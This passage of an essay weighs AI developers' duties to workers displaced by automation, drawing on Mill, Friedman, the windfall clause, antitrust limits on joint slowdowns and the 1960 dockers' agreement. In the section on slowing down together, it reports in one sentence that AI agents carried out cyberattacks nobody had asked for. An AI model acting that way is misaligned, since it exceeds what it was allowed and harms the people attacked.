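Kapoor and colleagues raise another doubt about how much developers control. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than its abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. If an insurer needs six years to rewrite its procedures, satisfy its regulators and learn to trust the software, a developer that delays its model by six months will hardly affect when the insurer's last clerk leaves.

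This may well be true of most large employers, and workers would then be likely to adapt gradually without anyone planning it. But change that is slow across the economy can be sudden at a single workplace. If a sixth of insurers automate each year, the industry takes six years, while the clerks at each company may get only a few weeks' notice. Developers also work to remove the obstacles by training customers' staff and building agents that fit into existing software. A company that sells customers ways to shorten institutional delays can't fairly cite those delays as a protection for workers.

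If institutions do limit the pace of change, preparation should focus on those institutions. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they warn against defending the status quo for its own sake, as they think opponents of self-driving cars have done. For the clerks, this would favour better unemployment insurance and training over a rule that only people may approve claims.

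### Fair competition and the role of government

The fourth premise, that whoever knowingly causes serious, avoidable loss for gain should reduce it, is too broad as it stands. It would have required the makers of electric refrigerators to reduce the losses of the men who delivered ice. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill pointed out that anyone who wins a job or a contest benefits from another person's disappointment. He held that society recognises "no right, either legal or moral" to be spared such losses, and should step in only against fraud, treachery or force. On this view, a developer that sells better claims software without lying about it has not wronged the clerks.

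Mill defended competition because it serves the general interest. That defence is strongest when people who lose in one trade can find work in another, and much weaker if AI becomes the "general labor substitute" that Amodei describes. Mill treated machinery as a special case, writing in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that if investment in it ever seriously reduced the funds that supported labour, lawmakers should take "measures for moderating its rapidity". Even when machinery didn't reduce employment overall, he thought it was the government's responsibility to look after workers "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity".

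Friedman would have agreed about who should act. In his 1970 essay, he argued that a manager who spends the owners' money on social causes is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is elected officials' job. This objection is strong against a chief executive who secretly diverts profits to a favourite cause, but weaker when investors bought shares knowing about the company's public purpose, since Friedman accepted that owners may choose aims other than profit.

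Leaving everything to government also assumes that government will act in time. In June, Anthropic published Amodei's complaint that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He was arguing for faster legislation, but his point also makes it harder for a developer to tell displaced workers to wait for Congress. At a minimum, a company that considers workers' welfare the government's job shouldn't lobby against the taxes that would pay for it, and should give officials the information they need to plan.

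A narrower version of the premise avoids the refrigerator problem. It holds that a company should reduce losses it knowingly causes when they are severe and widespread, the victims can't easily protect themselves, and the cost of helping is small compared with the loss. The ice men probably don't qualify, because they could protect themselves by taking other work. Clerks may qualify if Amodei's forecast is right, but would not if Huang's is.

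The insurer's part in the dismissal also reduces the developer's share of the duty but does not remove it. Mechanize is even further from the dismissal. According to *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), it builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn to do jobs. Distance from the dismissal should not be a complete excuse, because responsibility would then disappear whenever enough companies took part. A more reasonable rule would divide responsibility according to how much each company gains and how much it can help.

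### A mission as a promise

Developers with a public mission may have duties that an ordinary software company does not, because making a promise creates duties towards those who rely on it. Some engineers presumably joined OpenAI or Anthropic partly because of the company's mission, donors gave OpenAI money for its mission, and attorneys general considered it when they approved OpenAI's reorganisation. All of them could reasonably complain if the company abandoned its mission.

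It is less clear that a claims clerk could complain of a broken promise. She may never have heard of the mission, and probably made no decision because of it. She is more like a child whose uncle promised her parents that he would pay for college. He owes it to the parents to keep his word, and the child would benefit if he did, but it is debatable whether breaking it would also wrong her.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that it was not seeking job displacement and was working to prevent or minimise it. A clerk has a much better case against the company because of this statement, which is specifically about workers. She might rely on it, for example by deciding not to retrain yet. If Anthropic then did little to minimise displacement, it would have misled her about something important to her livelihood. Mechanize has made no such promise. It is uncomfortable that the company that announces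 good intentions takes on a duty that its blunter competitor avoids, but promises normally work this way, and Anthropic has presumably gained staff, customers and public trust from its reputation.

### Compensation and the windfall clause

A separate argument for helping workers concerns who gains from automation. Barnett told The New York Times that if society becomes much wealthier, the gain "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quotes the remark and argues that automation is good only if the people who did the work end up better off.

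Economists have argued over this since the 1930s. By a test associated with Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Barnett's remark seems to apply something like this test. But compensation doesn't help the clerk if nobody pays it. If the gains are as large as Mechanize expects, the winners can easily afford to compensate the losers, which strengthens the case for doing so.

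The principle that winners should compensate losers applies to many others besides AI developers. When an insurer replaces clerks with AI, the insurer and its customers get most of the gain, so a broad tax would fit the principle better than a charge on developers alone. A developer's share of the duty is small at first but could become very large if AI companies earn extraordinary profits.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any such profits. Its example schedule for these contributions is based on the size of the world economy, now about $120 trillion a year.

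| Annual profit as a share of world output | Approximate profit today | Share given away within this band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Below $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company can sign such a clause cheaply today because it will probably never have to pay. This makes agreement easier, and signing early settles the terms before anyone knows who will win. But the low chance of payment also makes the clause nearly useless to the first people who lose their jobs. If Anthropic reached its reported sales target of almost $200 billion a year and kept its 11% margin, it would make about $22 billion in profit and owe nothing. Even a company with $1.2 trillion in annual profit would owe only $10.8 billion. In a clause meant for displaced workers, payments would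 have to begin at much lower profits or depend on how many people had lost their jobs.

### What a public warning changes

Executives sometimes speak as if being honest about job losses were itself responsible. Honesty is better than lying. In *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), which The Star reprinted from The New York Times, the reporter joked that executives "at least had the decency to lie about it" in the past, when they assured him they were augmenting workers, not automating them.

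A warning fulfils a duty only towards people who can use it. A label giving a ladder's limit as 100 kilograms lets a heavier buyer choose another. But a claims clerk can't tell from Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs whether to retrain, when, or for what. The warning is more useful to a government, because it can improve unemployment insurance without knowing which occupations will shrink first.

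A company that has publicly predicted the harm also can't later say that nobody saw it coming. If warnings had no other effect, executives would have a good reason to keep quiet. Lawyers may already advise them to, since Anthropic tells investors that opponents in court could cite its statements about danger. It would be fairer to judge a company by what it knew or should have known, whether or not it said so. Keeping quiet would then not reduce a company's responsibility to workers, and warning them early and in detail would meet part of it.

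### Agreements to slow down together

Senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. If each company would slow down provided that the others did, an agreement seems the obvious solution. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress. He listed economic disruption among AI's serious risks, but his two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal the same day.

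Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

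The legal danger remains even if this suit fails. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), published before Amodei's proposal, explains that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn some agreements, including those to limit output, without hearing any justification, and a joint pause could easily look like an agreement to limit output. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A company that lost could owe three times the damages.

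Good motives may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the law. An agreement to protect jobs would probably be even harder to defend than one to prevent accidents, because its whole purpose would be to keep employers from buying a cheaper product, the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that accepting safety as an excuse could lead courts to consider many other "social and economic objectives". Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption for AI companies but welcomed official guidance.

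Congress could grant an antitrust exemption anyway. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Some senators had tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and less antitrust enforcement, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026)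 also question the companies' motives, calling the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. With this much resistance to an exemption for safety, one for protecting jobs seems very unlikely.

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Without one, developers could still help workers by publishing comparable data on how customers use their models or jointly paying for a large retraining trial, neither of which would limit what they sell. They should be more careful about agreeing to add a 5% charge to every sale to pay for the trial, since a court might see that as price fixing.

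### Who may set the pace

Developers might have no moral right to slow automation for workers' sake, even if the law allowed it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can punish the banks. Earlier, when Amodei proposed stricter rules in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

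The objection also applies to jobs. A developer that withholds an AI agent that processes insurance claims to protect clerks is also deciding that a nurse should keep paying more for her insurance, though neither she nor the clerks elected it. Releasing the agent as soon as possible also makes a decision for them without their vote, so no launch date is neutral. People generally accept that a company may decide when to sell its own product, but they are much less willing to accept that a group of companies may decide when anyone can buy such a product at all.

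Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would give people more time to deliberate. Leicht thinks most people would reject the bargain that advocates of full automation offer, and that the public should have a say even if it is wrong. He would rather speed up institutions than slow AI research, but he warns enthusiasts that a public backlash will stop them if they move too fast.

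The objection that companies lack authority is much stronger against their setting the pace of automation than against their paying to prepare workers for it. A company doesn't need a mandate to publish data, give early notice or pay for a clerk's training. If it also wants to influence the pace, it could seek the affected workers' consent, as shipping companies did on the American West Coast in 1960.

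### The dockers' agreement of 1960

Until then, dockers on the West Coast had loaded most cargo by hand, under rules that limited the weight of each load and set the number of men in a gang. The rules protected jobs but wasted a lot of labour. The dockers' leader, Harry Bridges of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, concluded that the union couldn't hold off machines forever and should sell its consent while employers still needed it. In October 1960, after several years of talks, the union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Union members approved it by about two to one.

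Employers gained the right to bring in machines and drop most of the restrictive rules. In return, they paid $29 million over five and a half years, mostly at $5 million a year. They promised not to lay off any fully registered docker because of the changes, and used part of the money to guarantee these men a minimum income if work ran short. A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 when he retired at 65, or leave at 62 and receive the same amount at $220 a month for three years. That was well over a year's pay at the basic wage of about $2.80 an hour.

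The agreement achieved its main aims for the men it covered. Output per hour rose by roughly 40% in five years, and the employers saved several times what they had paid. Cargo also increased, later helped by the Vietnam War, so the income guarantee was never needed. In 1966 the fully registered men shared the roughly $13 million left in the guarantee's part of the fund, about $1,200 each. But much of the early productivity gain came from heavier loads and smaller gangs rather than machines, so some men were working harder.

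Partly registered dockers and casual workers, who filled in when the ports were busy, had no such guarantees. Nor did the young men who would otherwise have become dockers. As with Amazon's plan to avoid hiring, a promise of no layoffs protected insiders and moved the loss to outsiders. The parties renewed the agreement in 1966, but shipping containers then reduced the need for dockers much further, and in 1971–72 the union went on strike for 134 days. The settlement included a new weekly pay guarantee. A single payment for the right to mechanise had not covered later improvements in the technology, and AI is improving much faster than cargo handling did.

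The case strongly supports the premise that time and money reduce workers' losses, and it counts against the claim that compensation must make automation unprofitable. It gives much less support for relying on a company's conscience. The shipping companies paid because the dockers could close every port on the coast. Claims clerks have no comparable power, and only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. The shipping companies also employed the dockers, knew who they were and kept the savings. Insurers are in that position today, while AI developers are closer to the firms that made the cranes.

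Insurers could afford a similar bargain. The $5 million a year, divided among somewhat more than 10,000 fully registered men, was about 8% of a full-time basic wage, which for a clerk earning $60,000 would be $4,800 a year. If an insurer replaced half its clerks with software that cost $12,000 a year for each clerk replaced, it would save $24,000 a year for each clerk it originally employed, so the payment would be a fifth of the saving. American courts generally exempt genuine bargaining between a union and a group of employers from antitrust law, so insurers could agree on the pace of automation with their clerks' union, while Anthropic and OpenAI could not agree on it with each other. A developer could encourage such bargains on its own by giving insurers several months' notice of what a new agent will do, or by charging them less if they reach an agreement with their staff before installing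 it.
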